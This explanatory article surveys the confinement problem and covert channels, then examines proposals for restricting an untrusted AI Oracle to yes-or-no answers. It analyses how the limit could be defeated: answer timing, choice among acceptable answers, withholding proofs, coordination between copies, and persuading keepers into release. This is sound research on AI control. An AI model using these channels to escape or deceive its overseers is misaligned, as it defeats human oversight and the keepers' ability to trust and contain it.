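# Limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, and the covert timing channels that can defeat the limit

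## What does it mean to confine a program, and what is a covert channel?

In computer security, confining a program means running it so that it can pass information to others only through the outputs its operators have allowed. The idea comes from the early 1970s, when strangers' programs ran side by side on shared computers. Some writers on AI safety have since applied it to a powerful AI that its builders do not trust. They would isolate the system, ask it questions and let out as little as possible in reply, at the extreme a single yes or no. Such a system is called an Oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defines Oracles as confined AIs "that can only answer questions", and according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, the name came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

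A yes-or-no answer is attractive because the Oracle's keepers know its size in advance, and one word is too short to contain a computer virus or a persuasive speech. But the restriction applies only to the answer itself. If the Oracle can also affect when the answer arrives, or how hard the machine's fan runs, anyone who watches those things learns more than yes or no. Computer scientists were working on this weakness long before anyone proposed an Oracle, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

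### Lampson's customer and the borrowed program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program that somebody else wrote, called the service, and gives it private data. The service's owner expects payment and must not learn the data. Lampson identifies two ways the service could harm the customer. It may do its job badly, or it may leak, which means transmitting the data to its owner. The customer can use wrong outputs as evidence to claim restitution, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

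Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak information, however it was written. He accepted that some programs might not work under confinement. This standard is demanding, but very useful for anyone dealing with an untrusted AI because it does not depend on reading the program or guessing its intentions.

He listed seven possible leaks, most of which use storage. A service with a memory can collect data and give them to its owner the next time the owner calls it. It can also write a permanent file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time, or send a message to one of the owner's programs. A subtler leak requires no writing. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading, so a program can detect whether another has the file open. The service can therefore pass on its data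 one bit at a time by opening and closing files it is allowed to read.

A service can also leak private data through its bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to what Lampson put at a few bits or tens of bits. Another leak is through the load on the machine. A service that varies its mix of computing and input/output changes the performance of the whole system, and a program running at the same time can observe the change. Other programs disturb the signal, but Lampson argued that a suitable encoding gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

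Lampson sorted the ways a confined service can leak information into three categories. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the customer's bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

Lampson first requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it preserves nothing from one call to the next. A memoryless program is confined if it is also totally isolated, meaning that it calls no other program. Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical", because every program depends on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that hands out files, memory and processor time, and even innocent requests to the supervisor can leak information. He therefore relaxed the rule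 to transitivity, which lets a confined program call other programs but requires any that the customer does not trust to be confined too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in any system of even moderate complexity, and his own list included only the possibilities he had been able to think of.

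Lampson regarded storage channels as fairly manageable once identified. If somebody wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can give the program a copy, so the writer never finds out that anyone was reading. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. Customers therefore write their own bills, as they do with industrial purchase orders, but the service can refuse the job. The supervisor makes the program's effect on covert channels match the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. This may be very inefficient. A more efficient option for a customer willing to accept some leakage is to bound the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them.

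Some later papers misreport parts of this. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, credits Lampson with two types of channel and leaves out storage. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, keep all three categories but describe masking as the caller's ability to distinguish a program's inputs into legitimate and covert channels. Lampson's condition is much stronger. It requires the caller to set those inputs, because distinguishing them would not stop a leak.

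### How the meaning of "covert" shifted

Lampson's categories have since changed. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that specialists now call both storage channels and timing channels covert, and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as a separate subject called information hiding. A timing channel conveys information through when an event happens rather than through the event's content.

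A story Millen tells about himself partly explains the change. He had just proved that the core of a secure operating system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of formal rules meant to keep secret information from people with lower clearance. The system's designer then explained to him that a secret process could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the leak was still possible because models of that kind governed who could read and write which data, and nobody had thought of the free space on a disk as data.

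Later definitions are meant to cover such cases. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, collects five definitions, starting with Lampson's. Richard Kemmerer's, from 1983, covers any channel that uses "entities not normally viewed as data objects", which includes both the disk quota and Lampson's open-file trick. Under the last of the five, communication between two parties is covert if the system's mandatory security rules forbid those two to communicate, so the same signal can be covert in one system and legal in another. An Oracle's keepers therefore have to say exactly which outputs they allow before anyone can search for the rest. If they have approved a progress indicator, the information it shows is legitimate, but the same information sent through the cooling fan, Yampolskiy's example,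 is covert.

The distinction between storage and timing channels is harder to maintain. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, defines a storage channel as one process writing a storage location that another reads, and a timing channel as one process altering its use of resources so that another observes a change in response time. Gligor keeps the distinction for consistency with those criteria but says there is no fundamental difference in theory. The sender and receiver always need something that one can alter and the other can observe, and a way to synchronize. If they synchronize by a clock, it is a timing channel; if they use additional stored variables, it is a storage channel. Replacing one method with the other converts the channel. Wray (1992) likewise described channels with aspects of both. A much-discussed example is the arm of a disk drive,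 which stays where one program's request moved it, as a stored value would, and whose position another program can infer from the way its own requests complete. Millen half-jokingly said he could not decide whether this was a timing channel with a storage exploitation or the reverse. The question matters in practice because a designer who wipes every file and register after use may still leave a channel that a program with a clock can exploit.

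In information hiding, two parties may talk only about approved subjects, and one of them slips extra content into an approved message. Millen's standard example is a picture whose least significant bits spell out something else. An Oracle that writes essays can hide a lot of extra content in its choice of words and the order of its points. Limiting it to yes or no is a good defence against this because it leaves almost no room to hide anything beyond the choice of the answer itself, but the limit does not reduce covert channels.

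A side channel, unlike a covert channel, has no deliberate sender. Crowell and colleagues give the example of Paul Kocher's timing attack, in which an observer measures how long a computer takes to perform cryptographic operations and deduces the secret information it is processing. The physical path may be the same as in a covert channel. A side channel leaks whatever the program's normal operation happens to reveal, which the designer can hope to measure. But when there is a deliberate sender, the designer has to assume it uses the best encoding the channel permits. An untrusted AI calls for this stricter assumption, though even an entirely honest AI could leak information through a side channel.

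Covert channels are awkward to exploit because a planted program has to find the data, encode them and send them slowly to a cooperating receiver without setting off alarms. Millen reports that people who asked whether any malicious party had ever tried this got no reply for years because the question was too sensitive, until Bob Morris answered with just "Yes" at a workshop.

### Bits, entropy and capacity

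Lampson's easier option, setting a bound, requires a unit of information. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured a message by the logarithm of the number of alternatives from which the sender picks it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word J. W. Tukey suggested. A fair coin toss has two equally likely outcomes, so reporting the result conveys log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A fair die has six, so reporting a throw conveys log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, these amounts can be added. A coin and a die together have twelve possible outcomes, and log₂ 12 is about 3.585, the sum of the two amounts. If Lampson's bill can be any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, it has 1,024 possible values and can carry ten bits.

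Often the outcomes are not equally likely, and then a message tells the receiver less on average. Entropy is the measure that allows for this. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For the fair coin and the fair die, this gives the same figures as before. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because anyone who knows about the bend already expects heads. A die that shows a six half the time, and each other face one time in ten, has an entropy of about 2.16 bits. A yes-or-no answer therefore conveys at most one bit on average, and it conveys that much only if the receiver thought yes and no equally likely beforehand.

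Channel capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably, in bits per second or per use. Shannon's simplest example is the teletype, which has 32 symbols of equal duration. Each symbol carries five bits, so a line that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. More generally, Shannon defined the capacity of a noiseless channel as the limit of log N(T)/T as T grows, where N(T) is the number of different signals that fit into a time T. An Oracle that answers yes or no every hour, on the hour, can produce 2ᵀ different signals in T hours, so its capacity is one bit per hour. If it can choose any of 60 distinguishable minutes for each answer, the choice of minute can carry up to log₂ 60 bits, or nearly six, in addition to the one bit that its keepers meant to allow.

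Noise lowers capacity, but a noisy channel can still carry a reliable message. As Gligor explains, error-correcting codes use part of the rate for redundancy to remove most of the errors, which is the theory behind Lampson's remark about the load. Even a slow channel can leak something valuable if it stays open long enough. The Orange Book treated 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. But Millen observes that a person's most valuable secret may well be a 512-bit encryption key. A channel carrying one bit per second would leak that key in under nine minutes.

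### When the confined program is an AI

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined a confinement problem for AI, and most of Lampson's roles apply easily to it. The AI is the service, and the people who ask it questions are the customer. The supervisor is everything between the AI and the rest of the world: the operating system, the hardware, and the staff who start the machine and read its screen.

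It is harder to say who corresponds to the owner, who receives the leaked information, when the confined program is an AI. The receiver might be a person outside waiting for a signal, or another AI system on the same hardware. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) treats both the service and its owner as AI agents. A later run of the same AI could also pick up what an earlier run left behind, which is why Lampson's requirement that the program be memoryless matters here too. The receiver could also be the AI's keepers, a case Lampson did not need to cover.

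Lampson's rule stops a program from passing information to anyone *except its caller*. The caller is the customer who supplied the data, so learning about it does him no harm. With an Oracle, the callers are among the people at risk. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) describes the dangers that an AI under test might tamper with the test, copy itself to the internet or talk its operators into doing something dangerous. The AI could persuade its operators through the approved output, without any flaw in the confinement. Lampson's customer also knows how much data he handed over, and the service cannot leak more of it than that. An AI can compose its own messages, so the size of a secret does not limit how much it can send.

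Security engineers would call this a matter of integrity, which means keeping untrusted input from influencing important operations, rather than secrecy. Gligor stresses that covert channels threaten both. In his example, an accounts-payable program contains planted code that receives signals over a covert channel from a user who is not trusted with payments, and prints improper cheques when that user prompts it. No secret leaks in this example. The damage comes entirely from what the receiver does in response to the signal, and a signal from an Oracle could do damage in the same way.

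Masking, too, works only in part. Lampson's customer can dictate the bill because he can calculate it from the published prices, but the keepers of an Oracle cannot dictate its answer, because if they could, they would have no reason to ask. They can try to dictate everything else about the output, including when it appears. For the answer itself, they are left with Lampson's less demanding option, which is to limit how much information it can carry. A single yes or no is about the tightest limit that still allows an answer.

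## Who proposed yes-or-no AIs, and what exactly did they propose?

Between 2010 and 2017, writers on AI safety developed several versions of the yes-or-no idea. Some wanted to stop an AI from persuading people to release it. Others worried that a correct and useful answer might have something harmful hidden in it. Every version shortens the AI's answers and also sets a condition on its memory, its motives or the questions it gets. Most of the disagreement is about these added conditions.

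### Throttling, and wiping the memory after each answer

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed ways of controlling an Oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Much of their concern was what an Oracle might do to the people who question it. Armstrong and O'Rourke later summarized the danger in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A skilled Oracle could blackmail or bribe its controllers, or win them over by feigning benevolence. It could also give answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it.

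Throttling means limiting how many different answers an Oracle may give, or how often it may answer. In the strict 2012 version, the Oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It would have to spread any attempt to manipulate its questioners over many answers, which gives them time to notice a pattern or stop asking. How much throttling slows manipulation depends on how many questions people go on to ask.

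The third word raises the maximum information in each answer from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Without it, though, an Oracle that does not know the answer, or that has received a badly posed question, has to say something misleading, and its keepers could not tell a confident "no" from a guess.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested resetting the Oracle after every answer, so that it always starts from the same state and remembers no earlier question. The reset is meant to stop an Oracle from studying its questioners over many conversations and gradually manipulating them. Lampson also required confined programs to be memoryless, but his aim was to protect a customer's data.

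Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an AI would have many ways around the reset, and that the reset would help only with certain kinds of system. The reset wipes the machine's memory but not the questioners', so any effect an answer had on the staff remains when they ask the next question. An AI that can work out what a fresh copy of itself would do may also be able to coordinate with that copy without remembering anything. The reset is better suited to a system that merely adapts to the people questioning it, without planning ahead, because it removes what the system has learned about them.

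The same survey suggested other checks that combine well with short answers. The keepers could mix in test questions whose answers they already know, or put one problem to several different AIs and compare the results. One-word replies are easy to compare, but agreement between them proves less than agreement between long ones, since two systems answering yes or no at random will agree half the time. The paper concluded that an Oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

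### Asking only what people could find out for themselves

Throttling does not restrict which questions people ask, but Yampolskiy made the choice of question the main safeguard. His paper replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed keeping AIs in sealed virtual worlds until people could judge whether the AIs were safe. Chalmers saw that a perfectly sealed world would be useless because its makers could not observe it, and that observing it would let some information out. Yampolskiy accepted that some information must get out and graded the possible arrangements from unrestricted conversation to no communication. He chose a level in between, where people ask the AI only "safe questions".

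A safe question, in his sense, is one that a human could answer without the AI, but more slowly. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are about equally likely to succeed. The AI only has to name the one to try first. If it names the wrong one, humanity still gets the cure, but three years later.

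Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who picks at random finds it after three years half the time and after six years otherwise, so the average wait is four and a half years. An honest and well-informed AI cuts this to three, and a hostile one stretches it to six. Compared with tossing a coin, the AI can save or waste eighteen months on average. Yampolskiy likened it to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test, in the sense that the scientist could have arrived at any choice it recommends by luck. For one question, this limits the harm whether the AI is honest or hostile. The limit is weaker for a long run of questions, because an AI, unlike a coin, can be wrong every time it matters.

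Besides requiring that humans be able to answer the question themselves, Yampolskiy set two conditions: the question should have two possible answers, and they should be about equally likely. The first limits the reply to a single bit, which in his view makes it hard to hide another message in it. The second keeps either reply unremarkable, though it doesn't make the message any smaller. If the scientist had thought one cure almost hopeless, an AI that recommended it would be moving people a long way from what they would otherwise have done. Yampolskiy's rule prevents anyone from asking the AI such a question.

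He proposed that a group of experts decide which questions qualify, and this is the weakest part of the scheme. To certify the cancer question, the experts must know that each cure is worth three years of testing, that neither trial could do serious harm, and that the odds are roughly even. Experts who know this much have already done much of the work of solving the problem. A superintelligent adviser would be most valuable when they know less, but then they cannot honestly say that the question is safe. The cancer case also works because, if the first cure tested fails, researchers can test the other. Many decisions can't be corrected this way. If both cures work but have different side effects, the AI's one-bit answer determines which one patients get.

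Yampolskiy believed that the protocol would be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had a full description of it. Cryptographers hold ciphers to the same standard. He also proposed that only unintelligent programs with no power to release the AI should supervise it and pass messages. This would leave the AI no human supervisor to persuade, though it might find flaws in the programs. He also wanted important modules of the AI to run under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them, so that the AI could use those modules but not analyse them.

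Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible, and hoped the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find something better. Asking a safe question with a one-bit answer also doesn't close covert channels, such as the cooling fan in his example.

### A filter that answers on the AI's behalf

An earlier proposal does cover one such channel, the timing of the answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published it on LessWrong as *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010). He asked readers to imagine a genie far cleverer than all human scientists combined, which hates its owner and wants to destroy civilization. The genie is in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter that the owner controls.

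The owner wants solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. Christiano rejected a filter that would pass any message containing a correct proof and block everything else, because a valid proof can still have a threat encoded in it. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. There are usually many correct solutions, and the genie would choose among them to serve its own ends.

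The filter hides the proof from the owner and reports only whether it received one. An ordinary yes-or-no Oracle can lie with either answer, but here the genie only hands over a proof or fails to, and a checking program reports the result, so a "yes" cannot be false. The genie can affect the report only by withholding a proof it has. The owner learns that a solution exists without seeing it, but he can reconstruct one piece by piece by putting further questions to new genies.

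The filter would be of little use if the genie could choose when to hand over its proof and the owner saw the report immediately. Christiano addressed this in a parenthesis by having the filter accept messages only during, say, the first ten minutes and always report after exactly ten minutes. The owner then sees the same answer at the same time whether the proof arrived in the first second or the last. However, if the genie needs eleven minutes, the filter reports "no". When a reader asked about a genie that stalls, Christiano replied that an AI which cannot change what the filter reports has no way to affect the world.

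The scheme still had to stop the genie from withholding proofs that it had, and it relies on the genie's motives to do this. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything else. The owner releases a genie that answers "yes" and destroys one that answers "no", and puts each question to a new genie. In AI terms, the system wants a reward button pressed before a punishment button. Christiano believed that this goal would be much easier to build into an AI than a goal that is good for humanity, because it is so simple to describe.

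Several of his readers disputed this assumption. They argued that genies in separate bottles could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict that the others were reasoning the same way. Some might then accept destruction so that a later one could get control of the outside world. Christiano answered that a genie that cares first about its own release has nothing to gain from a later genie's escape. Another commenter agreed with the logic but doubted that any real AI would have preferences that fit it. For instance, an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment afterwards.

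Christiano came to accept that his argument had a gap, because he could not prove that a rational agent with the right goal would do what he expected. An AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back if it suspects that it is a simulation and that whether the real button gets pressed depends on its restraint. He first marked this in the post as the unresolved problem and later added that the scheme does not work at all.

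The incentive is the part of the scheme that fails. Without it, the filter still lets through at most one bit, and a "yes" still means that a valid proof exists. But a "no" no longer means that the genie failed to find one. Genies that withhold proofs selectively could steer a series of answers towards a solution of their choosing, which the filter was meant to prevent. While still defending the scheme, Christiano said in a disclaimer that he did not think confining a hostile AI was a good idea. He considered it a useful exercise because working through the difficulties might teach people to design AIs that are safe from the start.

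### A list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke simplify the problem by assuming that the confinement is perfect, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offered guidelines for the separate problem of building such confinement, covering information leaks as well as social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the container.

The remaining risk is that the AI persuades someone to release it, and nobody knows how persuasive it would be. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing the Oracle surprisingly often convinces another player to let it out. They assume the worst rather than try to estimate the danger, reasoning that a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle will also be safe with a weaker one.

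Their model is a one-step decision. The Oracle receives a question and picks an output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ end the exchange. The output e stands for whatever message would eventually lead to the Oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward. Every other output brings strictly less, so any Oracle that maximizes its reward will choose e. This conclusion does not depend on what the message is or why it works.

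The low-bandwidth Oracle deals with this by excluding e from the answers it can give. The keepers draw up a list L of allowable answers, none of which could lead to escape, and the Oracle has to choose from it. Its goals are unchanged and it would still prefer e, so the safety comes entirely from the list. In the most restrictive case, L contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either word would get the Oracle released.

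For longer lists, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing only messages shorter than K. Nobody has a way to measure K. They concede that keepers who are unsure of K may have to accept a much smaller list than they want. In one example, they suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 different answers.

Keepers could also review and approve each entry on the list, but this does not always agree with judging the list by its number of entries. In a list of 2,048 company names, no name is likely to persuade anyone of anything, but the choice among them carries eleven bits. Approving the wording protects the person who reads the answer. If the danger is an outside accomplice with the same codebook, as in Lampson's original problem, only the number of entries matters.

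Picking stocks is the paper's own example. L is a list of companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the coming week. A possible reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies. The paper does not define r(o), but it is evidently the rank of the chosen company's shares at the end of the week, with 1 for the best. The reward is (|L| − 1)/(|L| − 1) = 1 for the best choice and 0 for the worst. With five companies, the possible rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The keepers ask, the Oracle names a company, the keepers act on the answer, and after a week they look up the rank and give the Oracle its reward.

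The episode ends there. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that the Oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. If it cared about the state of the world many questions later, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together amount to e.

An episodic reward removes the Oracle's incentive to influence later answers, whereas Ord's reset erases its memory of earlier ones. An Oracle with long-term goals might still try to help its successors even if it had no memory, but one whose only goal is the current episode's reward would gain nothing by doing so, even if it remembered everything. The reset is easier to check, because engineers can restore a saved copy of the program and compare the two files. To check that the Oracle's goals are limited to one episode, they have to know what those goals are, and Christiano's scheme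 failed because of a similar assumption.

### Which questions suit it

The reward can depend on an entirely subjective judgement instead of a formula. Armstrong and O'Rourke think that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle could deduce what its keepers want without being told, so the keepers could use it for goals they would recognize only on seeing them. For example, they might ask the Oracle to pick the research project most likely to succeed from a list. Funding only its choice would not show whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the same list, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better the keepers judge its choice to be.

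This method allows far more questions than Yampolskiy would. His experts must approve each question in advance as one that people could answer, while here people only have to be able to compare two results afterwards. But the Oracle then earns its reward by pleasing the judges, who are not always most impressed by the project that succeeded. Each use of the method also requires a second grant.

A harder problem is that people always read a low-bandwidth Oracle's answer, and reading it may change the facts. If the Oracle names a company and investors rush to buy its shares, the prediction comes true because the Oracle made it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this effect with their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer.

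Usually, the system shuts that Oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows its output to the keepers. Occasionally, at random, the system instead hides the output from everyone (an "erasure"), and an automatic process waits for the true result and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is R′ = I_E · R, where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The Oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its answers can therefore be as long as the keepers like, provided that the automatic grading cannot be manipulated, but they describe what would happen if nobody saw them.

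To test this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was erased, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the prediction was published, the company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6 under erasure, publishing the prediction changed the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

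An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions, as the low-bandwidth Oracle is, can be rewarded for a prediction that influences the outcome. In the same example, the prediction p matches the result when p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. An Oracle that published 10.5 would be exactly right and collect the full reward, although the company would have made only 6 if no prediction had been published.

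Good questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle are therefore those whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow a wider class that they call "top answer preserving". Knowing the answer may change the facts, so long as it does not change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which means that the Oracle gives no output. A question then qualifies if

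argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where o′ ranges over the answers in L. The left side is the answer that would earn the highest expected reward if the Oracle in fact stayed silent. The right side is the answer with the highest expected reward when people do hear it.

Suppose two stocks would rise by 5% and 4% without any announcement. If a recommendation from the Oracle adds half a percentage point, the first stock rises more whichever one the Oracle names, and the question passes. If a recommendation adds three points, naming the second stock makes it rise by 7%, against 5% for the first. Either answer would then be correct and earn the full reward, so the reward gives the Oracle no reason to prefer the stock that would have won anyway. The worst questions are like this one, because the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

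But the keepers have to estimate the effect of the announcement before they ask. This may be feasible for a stock, because they can keep the answer private and trade in small amounts. For a question about politics or war, a single word from an Oracle with a record of being right might influence the outcome more than anything else.

### The proposals side by side

| | Throttled Oracle (2012) | Safe questions | Filtered genie (2010) | Low-bandwidth Oracle (2017) |
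|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted outputs | "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | One of two answers | A program's report on whether the AI supplied a valid solution | Any entry on an approved list, at the extreme "yes" or "no" |
| Memory between answers | None, if the keepers add Ord's reset | The argument for a single question does not depend on it | None: a new AI for each question | Allowed, if the Oracle cares only about the current reward |
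| Kinds of question | Anything with a yes-or-no answer | Those that people could answer more slowly, with both answers about equally likely | Those whose solutions a program can check | Those whose best answer stays the same once people know it |
| Assumed motive of the AI | Possibly to manipulate its questioners | None in particular | Hostile, but puts its own reward first | To escape, and otherwise to earn the reward for this answer |
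| Timing of the answer | The three-word limit applies to content | The one-bit argument applies to content | Fixed: always after exactly ten minutes | Not mentioned |

Fixing the time of each reply would be a natural addition to the low-bandwidth Oracle, because the paper's model defines an output as anything the Oracle can choose. If the keepers approve two words but let the Oracle reply at any second within ten minutes, and someone can see which second it picked, the Oracle has 2 × 600 = 1,200 possible outputs, of which the keepers have checked two.

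## How much can a series of one-bit answers convey?

Suppose every answer arrives at a time the keepers fixed in advance, so the Oracle controls only the choice between "yes" and "no". Each answer then conveys at most one bit. But people who go to the trouble of building a powerful Oracle will want to ask it more than one question, and n answers can convey up to n bits.

### Twenty questions

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam described a game in which one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions, starting with whether it is in the first half-million. Each answer halves the remaining range. Twenty answers are enough because a million is just less than 2²⁰, as Ulam noted in a passage quoted in *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014).

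A series of n yes-or-no answers can form 2ⁿ different patterns, and each pattern can stand for a different message. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 messages, and thirty can distinguish more than a billion. If the Oracle may also answer "undetermined", there are 3ⁿ patterns, or nearly 3.5 billion for twenty answers.

Limiting each answer to one bit therefore does not limit the total. An Oracle that answers once an hour produces 24 bits a day, enough to reveal Millen's 512-bit encryption key in about three weeks. In a year it produces 8,760 bits, or roughly 1,100 characters of ordinary text. To limit the total, keepers must also cap the number of answers across all copies of the Oracle, because ten copies produce ten times as many bits.

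Keepers can also undo the restriction themselves by asking for a long answer one bit at a time. Christiano's filtered genie was meant to let its owner recover an entire proof from one-bit reports. The proof might be ten million bits long, or 1.25 megabytes, which is ample room for a computer virus.

### Two halves of an answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke return to their example of keepers who trust messages of up to five bits to show how harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. The keepers now have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and a second Oracle for the other five. Each Oracle chooses from the same list L of 32 safe messages. But the keepers read the two messages together, and they have not judged any of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. The set of pairs, which the paper writes as L × L, can therefore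 be unsafe even when L is safe.

The danger comes from the timing of the Oracles' rewards. If the keepers can judge the answer only once they have all ten bits, neither Oracle has been rewarded when the second one replies. Each may then expect to gain more by supplying half of a message that gets them both released than by answering the question. A single Oracle can collude with itself in the same way if its reward is not episodic.

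Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check each part of the answer before asking for the next. The keepers run the first Oracle, verify its five bits, reward it and shut it down, and only then start the second. Some answers cannot be checked in parts. If a lock opens only when all ten of its switches are set correctly, the keepers cannot tell whether the first five settings are right. If there are two locks with five switches each, they can test the first five settings on their own. According to the paper, the best questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle break down into small parts that can be checked separately.

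The keepers still read ten bits. The remedy works because the first five bits have to be correct, so they can begin a dangerous message only if that message happens to start with the same five bits. This assumes there is only one correct answer. If 64 of the 1,024 possible answers would open the locks, the Oracles can still convey six bits by choosing among them.

### Where a sender has room

An Oracle can hide a message only where it has a choice. If a question has one correct answer and the keepers accept nothing else, every Oracle that answers it will give the same reply. If the keepers would accept any of k answers, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits.

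The extra choices are easy to overlook. Suppose the keepers ask for the prime factors of a large number, and a program checks that the factors are prime and multiply to that number. Every whole number above one has exactly one set of prime factors, but the Oracle can still choose their order if the program accepts any order. Ten different factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the order can carry almost 22 bits. Requiring the factors to be listed from smallest to largest removes this choice.

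In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a 2010 LessWrong post, Christiano proposed quarantining an AI and releasing its answer only if a program had verified it. He had in mind problems with a single, checkable answer, and warned that a problem with several solutions gives the AI a limited channel of influence.

Cryptographers have proved that removing choice prevents leaks in a related setting. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) considered encryption software that somebody has secretly replaced with a version that leaks the user's key. Many encryption schemes tell the software to pick a random number for each message. The replacement can hide a leak in that number, because nobody can tell by looking at it whether it was really picked at random. Bellare and his co-authors call this "the danger of choice". They showed that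 the danger disappears in schemes where, for a given key, message and position in the sequence, only one encrypted text will decrypt properly. Even the person who planted the software cannot then tell its output from the original's, so the output reveals nothing extra.

The proof does not cover timing. It also requires every text the replaced software produces to decrypt correctly. The equivalent for an Oracle would be checking every answer.

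Most useful problems have more than one solution. A theorem may have any number of valid proofs, and Christiano's other post of that year, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a way to single one out. The owner of the filtered genie asks for a one-bit proof, then a two-bit proof, and so on, using a new genie each time, until the filter reports success at, say, ten million bits. He then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if not, whether there is one that begins with 1. Once he has the first bit, he finds the rest in the same way. He ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find or, if several are equally short, the first in numerical order. A commenter called jimrandomh explained that the procedure is meant to remove every freedom except correctness.

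At Christiano's estimate of two questions per bit, conveying the proof takes about 20 million questions. If a filter reports each answer after ten minutes and the owner asks the questions one at a time, that would take about 380 years.

He also sketched a method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The owner first finds the proof's length in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range, as in Ulam's game. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy. If there are N acceptable proofs, k conditions leave about N/2ᵏ, so the right value of k leaves just one. Finding that value takes another 40 or so questions. Finally, the filter lets the entire proof through.

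How much a genie can hide in a reply depends more on how many different replies its keepers would accept than on the reply's length. If only one message can pass the filter, a trillion-bit reply gives the genie no more room to hide information than an Oracle has in a yes-or-no answer.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that a genie in the slower procedure can lie about whether a proof is the shortest, because that is hard to prove. A program can check a proof in time roughly proportional to its length, but to rule out a shorter one it would have to try every shorter string, and for a proof of n bits there are nearly 2ⁿ of them. The final answer is therefore uniquely determined only if no genie withholds a proof it has found, and Christiano's incentives could not ensure that. The prime factors are a better case because the program itself can check that they are in the right order.

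Even if a question has only one correct answer and the keepers fully check it, the AI can still choose whether to give it. Over n questions, the pattern of answers and apparent failures can again take 2ⁿ forms, although each failure deprives the keepers of an answer and may make them suspicious.

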